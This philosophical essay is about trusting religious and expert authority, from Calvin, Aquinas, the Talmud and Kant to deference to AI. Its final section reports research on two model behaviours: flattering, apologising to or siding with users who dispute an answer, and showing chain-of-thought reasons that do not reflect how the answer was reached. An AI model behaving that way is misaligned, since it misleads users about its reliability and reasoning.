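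Calvin also thought the doctrine was dangerous, because ignorant people would accept the worst errors "as oracles" if they came in the church's name. Its defenders replied that such people believe nothing definite, since they accept each teaching only if it is the church's faith. In an old story, someone asks a charcoal burner what he believes, and he answers that he believes what the church believes. Asked what that is, he says that the church believes what he believes.

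Calvin conceded that some faith is implicit. Christ's disciples trusted him as their teacher before they understood him, and when the women reported that his tomb was empty, the disciples took the resurrection for a dream. The women had brought spices for his body, not expecting him to live again. Calvin accepted that all these people had faith of a kind, and said that everybody remains ignorant of many things in this life. He advised people to suspend judgement on such matters and keep their unity with the church. He objected to people who were content to know nothing, whereas the disciples wanted to learn.

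Aquinas had supplied most of a Catholic reply to Calvin three centuries earlier. The charcoal burner fails Aquinas's test as well as Calvin's, because Aquinas held that everyone must believe explicitly in the Incarnation and the Trinity. Calvin's attack therefore refutes the view that it is enough to believe whatever the Church believes, which Aquinas did not teach. Many churchgoers may have held that view, but that would be a reason to teach them better rather than to reject Aquinas's account of implicit faith.

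Christians still disagree about what a believer should do when the church teaches something definite that she cannot find in scripture. Aquinas would have her accept it, because he held that the universal church cannot err. Calvin thought faith depends on God's word as sunbeams depend on the sun, so he would not accept the church's authority in its place. His rule protects people better against bad interpreters, but it requires them to judge for themselves what scripture means. Even learned Protestants found this difficult. When Luther met the Swiss reformer Huldrych Zwingli in 1529, they could not agree on the meaning of "This is my body".

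### The oven of Akhnai

A famous story in the Babylonian Talmud, the main collection of rabbinic law and debate, is about scholars who disagree with God about what his law means. Posen Library's *Oven of Akhnai* gives it in English. Someone had cut a clay oven into rings and put sand between them. Rabbi Eliezer ben Hyrcanus, who lived in the first and second centuries, ruled that the oven was ritually pure because an oven in pieces is not a complete vessel and so cannot become impure. The other rabbis ruled that it was impure because it still worked as an oven. "Akhnai" means "snake", and the Talmud explains that the rabbis surrounded the oven with arguments as a snake coils around something.

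Eliezer gave every argument he could think of and persuaded nobody. He then said that if he was right, a carob tree would prove it, and the tree moved a hundred cubits (about 45 metres), or four hundred by some accounts. The rabbis answered that a carob tree proves nothing about the law. Eliezer called on a stream, which began to flow backwards, and they gave him the same answer. He called on the walls of the study hall, which started to fall. Rabbi Joshua told the walls that they had no place in an argument between scholars. They did not fall, out of respect for Joshua, but they remained leaning out of respect for Eliezer.

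Finally Eliezer appealed to heaven. A divine voice asked the rabbis why they were disputing with Eliezer, since the law always agreed with his view. Joshua stood up and quoted Deuteronomy, "It is not in heaven." Rabbi Jeremiah explained that God had given the Torah at Sinai and had written in it that people should follow the majority, so the rabbis pay no attention to a heavenly voice. Years later, Rabbi Nathan met the prophet Elijah and asked what God had done at that moment. Elijah replied that God had smiled and said, "My children have triumphed over Me."

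Joshua accepts that the voice is God's, but he claims that God handed over the power to interpret the law along with the law itself. Locke wanted people to ask whether a revelation really came from God, but Joshua's objection would stand even if everybody were certain that it did. Suppose the founder of a chess club writes one rule that players must remain seated and another that the committee settles disputes about the rules by majority vote. The committee decides that a man on a bar stool is seated. The founder protests that he meant ordinary chairs, and nobody knows better than he does what he meant. The committee's decision still stands, because his own rule gives it the power to settle the dispute.

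Another common reason to follow a majority is that it can be more reliable than its best member. If eleven rabbis each judge correctly 70% of the time, and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time, slightly more often than a colleague who is right 90% of the time. This is a good reason to outvote Eliezer before the voice speaks, but not afterwards, since God knows what he meant. In the story, the rabbis' ruling is binding even though it differs from what God meant.

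That makes sense for an oven, because purity is a legal status that a court can settle by deciding. A vote cannot settle whether the dead will rise, because the answer doesn't depend on what anyone decides. Interpreters who vote on a doctrine such as the Trinity therefore need another defence, for example that God keeps the vote from going wrong. Aquinas believed something close to this about the universal church.

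In the Deuteronomy passage the rabbis quoted, Moses tells all the people that the law is near enough for them to keep, so nobody needs to go up to heaven to fetch it. The Exodus verse warns against following a majority to do wrong, and the rabbis took their rule from its last few words. So they were relying on their authority as interpreters to show that they had it. Some circularity is hard to avoid, since somebody has to interpret the founding text before anyone can learn from it who should interpret it.

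The Talmud's story continues after God's smile, where many retellings stop. The rabbis collected everything that Eliezer had declared pure, burned it, and agreed to ostracise him. His pupil Akiva offered to break the news, fearing that someone tactless might tell him first and destroy the world. Akiva dressed in black, sat down four cubits away, and said, "it appears to me that your colleagues are distancing themselves from you". Eliezer tore his clothes, took off his shoes, sat on the ground and wept. A third of the world's olives, wheat and barley were damaged, and whatever he looked at burned.

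Rabban Gamaliel, the head of the court, was at sea when a great wave rose over his boat. He guessed the reason and told God that he had acted not for his own honour or his family's, but to stop disputes from multiplying in Israel. The sea grew calm. Imma Shalom, who was Eliezer's wife and Gamaliel's sister, from then on kept her husband from saying the prayer in which a person bows his head and pleads with God. One day she mistook the date, or in another version went to the door to give bread to a poor man, and then found him praying. "Arise, you already killed my brother," she said, and a horn from Gamaliel's house announced his death. She explained that, by a family tradition, every gate of heaven may be locked except the one for people whom others have wronged with words.

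In My Jewish Learning's *Bava Metzia 59*, the scholar Jeffrey Rubenstein concludes that God accepts majority rule, but not as a justification for causing pain. The story's details fit this reading well. God lets the decision about the oven stand, and the sea calms when Gamaliel says why he enforced it, so the rabbis' offence seems to have been their treatment of the man they had outvoted rather than their use of authority.

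Eliezer also owed it to the majority to let its ruling stand, but the rule he broke did not require him to think that the majority had understood God better than he had. The Mishnah, the older law code on which the Talmud comments, records his opinion of the oven alongside the opinion that defeated it. Elsewhere it explains that a later court may want to rely on a minority opinion. A defeated interpreter can therefore obey, keep his view, and hope that others will accept it.

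### Averroes and the few who can follow a proof

Averroes (1126–1198), a philosopher and judge in Muslim Spain, thought that skill in reasoning mattered more than numbers. His *Decisive Treatise*, a fatwa, or legal opinion, written for other jurists of his school, argues that Islamic law requires people capable of philosophy to study it. He held that truth cannot contradict truth, so if the apparent meaning of a verse conflicts with something philosophers have proved, the verse must have another meaning, which philosophers should look for.

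Averroes sorted people by the kind of argument that convinces them. Most respond to persuasive speech, some to debate that starts from accepted opinions, and a few to demonstration, which is proof from certain premises. He held that only this last group may reinterpret verses like the one about God's throne, and he found support in a verse about the Qur'an's ambiguous passages. If a reader pauses early in that verse, it means that only God knows how to interpret those passages. Averroes chose to pause a few words later, which makes it mean that only God and people with deep knowledge do.

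Averroes thought that everyone except scholars should accept the apparent meaning of the throne verse, and that scholars should not even tell them there was another. Someone who learns that God does not literally sit on a throne, but cannot follow the proof of what the verse means instead, has lost one belief and gained nothing. He compared scholars who reveal the other meaning to a man who persuades a doctor's patients that her advice is not strictly true, so that they stop following it but do not learn any medicine. He blamed the theologian al-Ghazali for putting such interpretations into books that anyone could read.

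Averroes asked more of ordinary believers than Aquinas did. Aquinas's learned Christians hold more explicit beliefs than the ploughman, but they add these to the beliefs they share with him, and their job is to pass them on. Averroes's philosopher may disagree with his neighbour about what a verse means, but has a duty to keep quiet about it, so the neighbour cannot judge his interpretation. Their disagreement has limits, because Averroes insisted that everyone must accept the existence of God, the truth of prophecy, and happiness or misery after death.

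Secrecy also prevents anyone from knowing whether the interpreters agree. When al-Ghazali accused philosophers of unbelief, one question was whether they had broken with the consensus of Muslim scholars. Averroes replied that nobody can establish such a consensus on theoretical questions, because scholars with an unusual interpretation would have kept it to themselves. This argument helps defend the philosophers, but it also means that a believer who wants to follow the best interpreters has no sure way to learn what they think.

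### Should an authority's verdict replace your own reasons?

The ploughman and Averroes's neighbour have few reasons of their own to weigh against what a scholar tells them. But someone who has thought about a question has to decide what to do with her own reasons once an epistemic authority has answered it. An epistemic authority is a person or source better placed than she is to reach the truth on that subject. The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that the authority's belief should replace the person's other reasons instead of being added to them, which is called preemption. She wants to show that people who value their autonomy can still accept traditional authorities, including the Catholic Church.

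She adapts the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light because the law requires it. The driver knows she is late, but she doesn't weigh that or the price of a ticket when deciding whether to stop. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority* quotes a further condition, that the reason to believe does not depend on the content of the authority's belief. If the authority had believed the opposite, a person who accepts that authority would have had just as much reason to believe the opposite.

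Zagzebski thinks people should treat someone as an authority if they judge, as conscientiously as they can, that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out themselves. It is also enough to judge that a belief taken from that person is more likely to survive their later reflection.

Her main argument concerns track records. Suppose an authority answers yes/no questions correctly 90% of the time, you answer them correctly 70% of the time, and your errors are independent of his. Out of 100 questions, the results should on average look like this:

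| | Authority right | Authority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 63 | 7 |
| You wrong | 27 | 3 |

You disagree on 34 questions, and he is right about 27 of them. If you always defer, you get 63 + 27 = 90 right. If you overrule him in a random half of your disagreements, you get

63 + 13.5 + 3.5 = 80.

Raz argues that any such compromise leaves you with some of your own errors. Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to choose green every time and are right 75% of the time. People choose green only 75% of the time, so they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

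### What preemption throws away

Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, replies that a person could follow an authority every time without setting her own reasons aside, by giving his opinion so much weight that it always outweighs them. The figures support this reply, because when you and the authority disagree, he is right in 27 of 34 cases (79%). Someone who weighs both opinions will therefore side with him anyway and get the same 90 answers right.

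A person who weighs her own judgment along with the authority's will also know better how confident to be. When they agree, the answer is right in 63 cases out of 66, or about 95%. If she considered only the authority's opinion, she would be 90% confident every time, which is too low when they agree and too high when they disagree.

Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, makes a similar case for keeping reasons that support the authority's answer. Suppose a botanist on an Alpine walk tells you that some purple flowers are Bavarian gentians, and you had already read enough to think so. If you now believe it only because she said so, you have dropped a good reason and gained nothing. If she turns out to be a fraud, you have no reason left to believe it unless you remember your reading. Defenders of preemption answer that the botanist has probably read the same things, so you would be counting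 one reason twice. That objection is fair to the extent that her errors and yours have the same cause, but your reading would still be useful if she lost her credibility.

Dormandy agrees with Zagzebski about reasons against the authority's answer. She thinks these reasons carry no weight, because a true authority will already have considered them, so preempting them is like "muzzling a toothless dog". Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, doubts that authorities have always considered them. He retells a story by the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should pass a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor called this nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński obeyed. The instructor knew the journey by heart, but he may never have considered the reasons behind his pupil's figure.

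Lackey points out that a person who keeps her own reasons can beat the authority's record by making exceptions. Suppose that in 5 of the 34 disagreements you are certain he is wrong, and that you are right in 4 of them. If you overrule him only in those 5, your score rises from 90 to 93. But if you are right in only 1 of the 5, it falls to 87, so the policy helps only people who are right more often than wrong when they are certain. Believers have no independent way to find out how often their certainty about a mystery is justified, so they cannot tell whether the policy would help them.

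### Bad communities

Lackey's most serious objection is that preemption can lock people into a bad community. A woman who grows up among white supremacists may reflect as conscientiously as she can and conclude that her leaders know better than she does, because she learned from them how to judge such things. Zagzebski's test would then make it rational for her to believe what they teach. The more isolated the group, the more likely its beliefs are to survive her reflection.

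Jäger answers that these leaders are not authorities, because an authority must be better placed to find the truth, not just seem so. This removes the problem from the definition, but he admits that it does not help people who have chosen the wrong authority.

The earlier figures show what such a person loses by preempting. Suppose she thinks her leader is right 90% of the time when he is right only 40% of the time, and that she would be right 70% of the time on her own. If she always defers, she is right 40% of the time instead of 70%. If she kept forming her own opinions, she would disagree with him on 54 questions out of 100 instead of the 34 she should expect, which would be a sign that something is wrong. She misses that sign if she stops consulting her own reasons. The problem is worse in real communities, because a leader who shapes his followers' opinions also reduces how often they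 disagree with him.

Zagzebski allows people to reject an authority who says something outrageous. If your doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, you will be surer that the dose is absurd than that she is a good doctor, so you can stop treating her as an authority. Lackey seems right to reply that this is just weighing the doctor's word against everything else you know, which preemption was supposed to rule out. And if a pastor has taught for years that women are morally inferior to men, his congregation may not find the teaching outrageous.

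Lackey returned to the subject in *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), which concerns experts who exploit others' trust. Hexsel defends a narrower version of preemption, under which people may rationally disagree with an authority in a limited range of cases, and argues that it does not leave them defenseless against such experts.

Lackey thinks people should treat experts as advisers. Jurors, for example, hear experts from both sides and weigh their testimony without having to believe either one. An adviser also has to explain and answer questions, which gives a listener something to judge even if she cannot tell which expert is more reliable. Jäger similarly says that good teachers want pupils to see where their own reasoning went wrong rather than discard it. Aquinas's master at Paris, who looked for reasons so that his students would not leave empty, was an adviser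 in this sense as well as an authority.

Asking religious interpreters to be advisers raises a difficulty. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She has not seen the scans and is relying only on the word of a competent colleague. Lackey thinks Matilda may know that the diagnosis is correct but should not announce it as an expert, because she cannot answer the patient's questions. A theologian can answer many questions about what the church teaches on the Trinity and how one doctrine fits with another. But if someone asks how she knows that God is three Persons, she has to say that she was told, and everyone who taught her would have to say the same.

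## Is it undignified to hold truths on another's word?

A theologian who can only say that her teachers told her, and that their teachers told them, may seem to have given up the independent judgment an adult ought to keep. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant made this charge in his essay "What Is Enlightenment?" (1784). The clergyman Johann Friedrich Zöllner had asked that question in a Berlin journal while defending religious marriage. Kant answered that enlightenment is humanity's emergence from "self-imposed immaturity".

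By immaturity Kant meant the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. *Kant on Enlightenment*, a chapter written for the Oxford Handbook of Kant, quotes his examples, including "a book that has understanding for me", a pastor who serves as a conscience and a doctor who decides on a diet. Anyone who can pay for these has no need to think. The book can be any book whose views a reader repeats without examining them. Kant didn't mean the Bible specifically, since he assumed people read it under a clergyman's direction. But he considered immaturity in religion the most harmful and disgraceful kind.

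Kant compared immature people to toddlers. Some let others do all their thinking, like a child in a baby walker who is not really walking. Others are like a child in leading-strings, who can walk but goes where the adult behind him steers. Nobody blames a child for being immature, because that is natural, but Kant blamed adults because he thought they stayed immature out of laziness or cowardice. He also suspected some of cunning, since people who follow the formulas of holy men can blame somebody else when they act wrongly.

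Kant thought that people can know some things on trust. Someone who reads in letters that a great man has died, for example, can come to know it once the local authorities announce the burial. On the philosopher Axel Gelfert's reading, Kant allowed people to rely on testimony about matters of experience, but not about anything the understanding can discover alone, so it is a mistake to believe in the immortality of the soul only because Plato did. This rule is less of an obstacle to believing in mysteries than one might expect, because a believer who takes the Trinity on trust is not neglecting a proof she could have found. If philosophers can prove God's existence, as Aquinas thought, the ploughman who takes it on trust seems more at fault.

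But Kant hardly distinguished religion from morality, and he held that nobody can pass moral responsibility to a clergyman, who will not and cannot take it. So an adult who lives by a creed he cannot judge has handed over a decision he is still responsible for, because that was easier than thinking.

### Three complaints

This charge combines complaints about autonomy, achievement and manipulation, which do not always go together.

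A grown woman whose father chooses her books and tells her what to conclude from them has lost some of her autonomy, even if she studies hard and he is always right. A man who takes a cable car to a summit sees what the climbers see but misses the achievement of climbing the mountain, though he chose freely and nobody deceived him. An investor who reads the accounts carefully and makes up his own mind may still lose his savings because somebody forged the accounts.

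Kant was concerned about manipulation. He wrote that leaders notice how comfortable immaturity is and exploit it by telling people that using their own understanding would be dangerous or even lethal. He also disliked comparing a pastor to a shepherd, because it likens the congregation to livestock.

### The tide and the pupil

Aquinas had considered part of this charge five centuries earlier. In the question on faith at New Advent, an objector argues that a thing's natural endowments should be enough to perfect it, so people should not need to believe anything above natural reason. Aquinas replies that when one nature is subordinate to another, its perfection depends on both its own movement and the movement the higher nature gives it. Water moves towards the centre of the earth on its own, but the moon makes it ebb and flow. People also have powers of their own, but their final happiness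 is to see God, which they can do only if God teaches them. They learn gradually, and a learner has to begin by believing, "as a disciple believes the master who is teaching him".

The comparison with the tide partly answers the complaint about autonomy. If people have a purpose that they cannot reach alone, then depending on help is not a defect. In *Natural Reason in the Summa contra Gentiles*, te Velde explains that Aquinas welcomed philosophical reasoning into Christian thought on condition that reason was no longer treated as autonomous, by which te Velde means as the measure of truth. But a person can accept that condition and still make Kant's complaint. She may admit that many truths will always be beyond her understanding and still insist on deciding for herself whom to believe, which is a choice the sea does not have.

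The comparison with a pupil is more useful, because Kant himself excused children. On Aquinas's view, every human being is a child where God's inner life is concerned. An adult could not see that God is three Persons through courage or hard work, so her dependence is not self-imposed. It is also temporary, since she will eventually see for herself. This partly answers the complaint about achievement, because the believer ends up with insight. But Aquinas describes the vision of God as supernatural, so she does not earn it as a student earns her understanding of a theorem.

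Neither comparison protects anyone from manipulation. A guardian who wants to stay in charge has a motive to tell adults that they are still children and will understand later. Augustine heard a similar promise from the Manichees, whose religion he followed as a young man. According to a passage quoted in the Vatican's *Fides et Ratio* (1998), they mocked mere belief and promised knowledge, then told their followers to believe myths that nobody could prove. Augustine thought the Catholic Church more modest because it openly asked people to believe what it could not demonstrate to them. He lived to see that the Manichees did not provide the knowledge they had promised, but nobody can find out in this life that a promise of sight after death is false.

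### If sight never comes

Aquinas's defence depends heavily on that promise. Te Velde points out that for Aquinas the way of revelation "does not end in faith", because people want to see what they believe. Revealed knowledge does not satisfy them in this life, since scripture discloses only part of the truth about God, and in obscure words. Belief is therefore a stage, valuable mainly for what follows it.

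Suppose an apprentice watchmaker follows her master's instructions for six years without understanding them, and he dies before he can explain. She has done nothing shameful, but she has not become a watchmaker, and her obedience has lost most of its point. If he never knew how to make a watch, he has also cheated her. The believer's hope could fail in the same two ways. The doctrine might be true though nobody ever sees that it is, or it might be false.

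In the fifth chapter of *The Summa Against the Gentiles*, Aquinas describes benefits that begin as soon as a person believes, which Freddoso sets out in *The Necessity for Revelation*. Truths beyond reason make people desire a happiness greater than any they can expect from this life, and so guard against despair. They remind people that God exceeds anything they can think of, and restrain those who believe they can measure the nature of everything with their own minds. They also give great delight, and even a very imperfect grasp of them perfects the soul. Te Velde notes that Aquinas was also answering people who thought it humble to leave divine matters to God alone. Aquinas cited Aristotle against them, who said that people should draw as near as they can to what is immortal and divine.

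The two kinds of failure would affect these benefits differently.

| Benefit | If the doctrine is true but nobody ever sees it | If the doctrine is false |
|---|---|---|
| A desire for something higher | It may improve people's lives, but nothing will satisfy it. | It may still improve their lives, but they long for something that does not exist. |
| A truer idea of God's greatness | It remains. | It remains if God exists and exceeds human thought in some other way. |
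| Less presumption | It remains. | It remains, though people may become presumptuous about the doctrine. |
| A slight grasp of the highest truths | It remains. | It disappears. |

The benefit of humility remains in every case, but people do not need a mystery to learn humility. Freddoso reports an argument from Aquinas, which requires no revelation, that people do not fully understand even the things they can see and touch, so they should not be surprised if they cannot comprehend God. Someone who thought the Trinity merely probable could also learn humility from it. Humility is therefore a weak reason for the completely firm assent that Aquinas asked for.

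Kant also wanted to correct presumption, but through other people's criticism. He believed everyone tends to see their own ideas as free of mistakes, and that they should counter this by publishing them and giving some weight to what others think. He made an exception for metaphysics, where he thought all human beings suffer from the same illusions and so cannot correct one another. Aquinas could fairly answer that this is where people most need a teacher who is not human, but they would have to use the same faulty minds to recognise that teacher.

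The slight grasp of high truths is the only benefit on the list that answers the complaint about achievement. Understanding part of a truth is worth something even to a person who did not discover it and could not work out the rest, just as it is worth hearing a few bars of a great symphony through a wall. But the person must understand some of it. Sperber's pupil Bob understands little more than that there is something to understand, while a believer who has worked through *Cur Deus Homo* understands more. Even if sight never comes, she will have had that partial understanding, provided that what she believed was true.

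### Depending on God

A believer may say that depending on God is nothing like depending on a pastor or a doctor, who are other human beings. Kierkegaard explores this difference in *Philosophical Fragments* (1844) by comparing two kinds of teacher. The book's invented author is Johannes Climacus. Evans (2026), in *Kierkegaard's Philosophical Fragments*, describes him as an ironical humorist who does not say which view is better.

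On the view that Climacus takes from Socrates, learners already have the truth within them. A teacher, like a midwife, only helps to bring it out, and it hardly matters who the teacher is. Climacus adds that no human being was ever truly an authority for another. He then supposes instead that learners lack the truth and, through their own fault, have lost the ability to understand it. Their teacher must give them both. That would mean remaking the learner, which no human being can do, so the teacher must be God. A disciple of such a teacher "owes nothing to any man, but everything to his divine Teacher".

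This is a good reply to the complaint about autonomy. A surgeon who restores a blind woman's sight does not do her seeing for her, and if God gives a person the ability to understand, the understanding is still hers. But the reply strengthens the complaint about achievement, since the learner starts out mistaken and contributes nothing to correcting the mistake.

The American philosopher James Rachels also thought that God's difference from human beings made the loss of autonomy worse. In *God and Moral Autonomy*, he treats "God" as a title, like "king". A king's subjects owe him limited obedience, but anyone who calls a being God acknowledges that its claim on them has no limits, and cannot consistently judge or defy it. His example is Abraham, who prepared to kill his son Isaac because God told him to, against his own wishes and his sense of what was right. Rachels concludes that no being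 could deserve such an attitude, and therefore that God cannot exist. Quinn, in *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy*, had already argued in 1975 that an earlier version of this argument was unsound.

Rachels is right that a believer cannot sensibly say, "God told me this, but he may be mistaken." This seems harmless, at least for statements, because, as Locke insisted, her own reason must still judge whether God has spoken. A monstrous message is evidence that it did not come from God. Kant thought Abraham should have answered that he was certain he ought not to kill his son, but not certain that the voice was God's.

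Rachels also mentions that Abraham bargained with God over the destruction of Sodom and talked him down from fifty righteous men to ten. Rachels considers this inconsistent with Abraham's role. But in the story God agrees to every offer, and in the Talmud God smiles when the rabbis overrule him about the oven. The people who told these stories evidently did not think worship ruled out argument.

The larger problem is that most believers, like the ploughman, depend on a priest's word as well as on God's. Kant called it unjust to make a layman follow "someone else's reason" in religion by requiring him to follow a clergyman. Climacus would have agreed with Kant on this point.

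### The scholar who turned away angels

The complaint about achievement also comes from inside revealed religion. Elijah of Vilna (1720–1797), a great authority on Jewish law known as the Vilna Gaon, is said to have refused heavenly messengers who offered to teach him Torah. Yeshivat Har Etzion's *Toil and Labor* quotes his explanation that he did not want learning "for which I did not toil".

The Gaon accepted revelation itself. He spent his life studying a text he believed God had revealed, and his pupil Chaim of Volozhin reported that the Gaon's soul went up to heaven every night and learned things there. The Gaon regarded these visions as a reward for his work and valued them less than what he worked out while awake. He also wanted no intermediary between himself and God. He borrowed an image from an old rabbinic story about a king's son who refuses food from his father's plate and wants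 only what is in his father's mouth. He saw hard study as the way to receive the Torah from God's own mouth.

His example suggests that a revelation takes away achievement only to the extent that it leaves people nothing to do, and a law that needs a lifetime of study leaves them plenty. Aquinas's "empty" student has lost something, as have Lessing's pupils if they are content with the total, but a student who goes on to ask why the answer is true has lost much less. Mysteries are a harder case than law. The Gaon could finish working out a passage, and other scholars could examine the result, but a theologian who studies the Trinity never comes to see that it is true.

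### Living by other people's word

If accepting things on trust were undignified, everyone would lack dignity to some degree, because everyone does it. Freddoso gives the examples of children trusting parents, patients trusting doctors, and colleagues in a laboratory trusting one another. John Paul II observes in *Fides et Ratio* that people believe far more truths than they verify, and asks who could personally assess the countless scientific findings on which modern life depends. This answers the most general form of the complaint about autonomy, but it does not show that every kind of trust is respectable. *Kant on Enlightenment* makes a similar distinction, finding Kant too drastic about doctors but more convincing about conscience.

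The pope adds that as people grow up they doubt and examine what they have inherited, and may then recover it through experience or further reasoning. Kant could have accepted that, but the two differ about where the examination may end. The First Vatican Council ruled that nobody may abandon the meaning the church has given to a doctrine. Kant thought that no generation may bind the next to an unalterable creed, because people could then not correct the creed's errors, and he called doing so "a crime against human nature". A Catholic would answer that a true doctrine contains no errors to correct. But if the church has made a mistake, the rule keeps people from correcting it. A believer's autonomy seems to depend more on whether she may change her mind later than on whether she began by trusting someone.

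John Paul II also argues that belief can be "humanly richer" than evidence, because it involves a relationship with the person one believes. A man whose wife tells him she is unhappy gains something he would not gain by reading it in her medical file. It is better to be told some truths than to discover them, which weakens the complaint about achievement, especially for those who hold that God reveals himself and not just information.

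Even so, people who all depend on one another's word can all be deceived, which leaves them open to manipulation. In ordinary life they have some protection, because witnesses contradict one another and lies come out. According to Freddoso, Aquinas warned against credulity as sternly as against presumption, and argued that Christianity did not look like a fraud because it had spread under persecution, without armies or promises of pleasure, and told people to despise wealth and fame. The argument has some force, because swindlers usually offer their victims something they want. But Christianity also offered eternal happiness, and a group that demands great sacrifices can be especially hard to leave, because its members do not like to admit that they gave up so much for nothing.

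Kant's own protection was freedom to publish. He thought a clergyman employed to teach his church's creed must teach it, but may say "Our church teaches this or that" without vouching for it himself. As a scholar, the same man should tell the reading public what he thinks is wrong with the creed. *Kant on Enlightenment* asks how candid such a clergyman could be with his congregation. It would be awkward for him to explain a doctrine he had attacked in print. But his parishioners, who cannot check the doctrine themselves, could at least read the case against it from someone who knew it well.

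## How far does the comparison with answers from AI hold?

Kant complained about people who relied on a book instead of their own understanding. People can now ask a large language model, an AI system that is trained on enormous amounts of text and replies in ordinary sentences. Some AI answers also resemble revealed truths in that no human had managed to work them out, and several writers have made the comparison.

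In *Good Shepherds* (2019), the American essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn compares AI programs whose decisions people can't explain with the God of the book of Job. Her first example is AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind. In a 2016 game of go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, it made a move so odd that everyone in the room took it for a mistake. Its creator couldn't explain the move, but it proved decisive. In the Bible story, Job demands to know why he is suffering, God asks where he was when God laid the foundation of the earth, and Job admits that he spoke of things he did not understand. Calvin and Luther likewise thought that nobody can judge God's will by human standards. O'Gieblyn also discusses the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who uses the name "Dataism" for the belief that people should obey algorithms they cannot understand, because the algorithms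 know them better than they know themselves.

O'Gieblyn does not recommend such obedience and ultimately favours a faith in which people stop looking for an intelligence that can give them definitive answers. The Vatican's note on AI, *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), said that putting something people have made in God's place is idolatry, and warned that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or seems to.

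The comparison with Job captures how it feels to get an answer from something one cannot question, but it is a poor guide to what people can find out about an AI's answers, because Job had no record of outcomes to examine. The spectators in Seoul only had to wait for the end of the game to learn that the move was good. O'Gieblyn also discusses software that predicts which criminal defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica compared its predictions with what the defendants later did, and found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk far more often than white defendants.

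### Opaque sources and opaque answers

Scientists have also used the word "oracle" for AI programs that predict accurately without giving anyone a theory they can understand, as in *A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024). One example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts the final shape of a protein, a long molecule that folds up on itself. The program does not explain how the molecule reaches that shape.

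Some scientists use such programs like a calculator, without asking what happens inside, while others try to find out. Kaiser and colleagues hope for an AI that produces theories people could test and understand without knowing how the AI found them. They point out that scientists don't have to submit measurements of their brain activity along with a theory.

People can understand an answer without understanding its source. Everyone could see where AlphaGo had placed its stone, even though nobody knew why it had chosen that spot. A religious mystery is different because believers say that both God and what he has revealed about himself are partly beyond their understanding.

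Kaiser and colleagues give an example similar to Toland's Blictri. If they told readers about a "barbarbar", readers would ask what it was, and the answer would have to use something familiar, such as that it is a mammal. On their account, scientists understand a theory when they can see roughly what follows from it without doing the exact calculation. This is close to Guillon's test of whether a person has grasped a sentence. An AI that had found a new idea could teach it by connecting it with ideas people already have, which is how Locke thought a revelation in words has to work.

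### When to defer to an AI

The philosopher Rico Hauswald argued in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025) that an AI system can be an epistemic authority. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) summarises his argument as saying that AI has this status because of how it functions. Users know less than the system, cannot see how it reaches its answers, and defer to it, much as they do with human experts.

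Zagzebski's question then arises again, whether an authority's answer should replace a person's own reasons. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the case for saying yes and then rejects it. The case rests on track records, as it does for human authorities, and it looks even better for a machine that never gets tired. But Lange thinks the standard objections to preemption also become stronger:

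- A system that is nearly always right looks infallible, so users assume that it has already considered whatever they know.
- Systems that choose what people read can shape the opinions by which those people would judge them.
- A doctor who accepts an unexplained diagnosis, and stops reasoning about the patient, has given up her own reasons and received none in return.

Lange concludes that users should add an AI's answer to their own reasons. They should defer to the AI unless at least one of four conditions holds, in which case they should withhold or reconsider their deference. The conditions also make sense for a believer, although Lange does not apply them to religion.

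| Condition | Example with AI | Religious equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system. | A hospital asks a program that reads X-rays about a patient's mood. | Nobody has validated any source on God's inner life. |
| There is evidence of bias or repeated errors. | An audit finds that the program often misses small tumours. | A scripture is wrong about something people can check. |
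| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees. | Two equally good programs give different diagnoses. | Another revelation, with equally good credentials, contradicts the first. |
| The user has a reason that the system plausibly did not consider. | The patient has just mentioned a symptom that is not in the file. | God has considered everything, but a priest may not have. |

The first condition implies that nobody should defer to anyone about the Trinity. A believer can answer that God needs no validation. That is true if the message comes from God, but the people who passed it on still need validation.

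Lange's rule is closer to preemption than it first appears. When none of the conditions holds, the user defers, and her own reasons make no difference to what she believes. They still matter, because she will notice that a condition holds only if she keeps thinking about the case. Lange also expects this continued thinking to help doctors and engineers keep skills they might otherwise lose.

Lange suggests that a user who thinks the system has overlooked something could tell it so and ask for a new assessment. This is useful only if the system responds to her reason and not to her displeasure. Alnasser and colleagues tested how 14 models responded when a simulated user disputed an answer with a stock phrase such as "That's completely false". Across 32,340 replies, the models kept their claim in 65%, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it in under 2%. In 85% of replies they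 apologised to the user, praised her or sided with her, often while repeating the same answer. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%.

These figures do not measure how often the models were right, but an example shows why a model's retreat may be weak evidence that its first answer was wrong. Suppose that 90 of a model's 100 answers are right, and that when a user objects without giving a reason, the model drops 10% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. It drops 9 right answers and 5 wrong ones, so 9 of the 14 answers it drops were right. A user can learn more by giving a reason and checking whether the reply addresses it.

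Many models also display reasons in a "chain of thought" before the final answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, warn that these steps do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. They add that people can come to trust a system simply because it gives an explanation, even a random one. They conclude that people should stop asking models to explain themselves to users.

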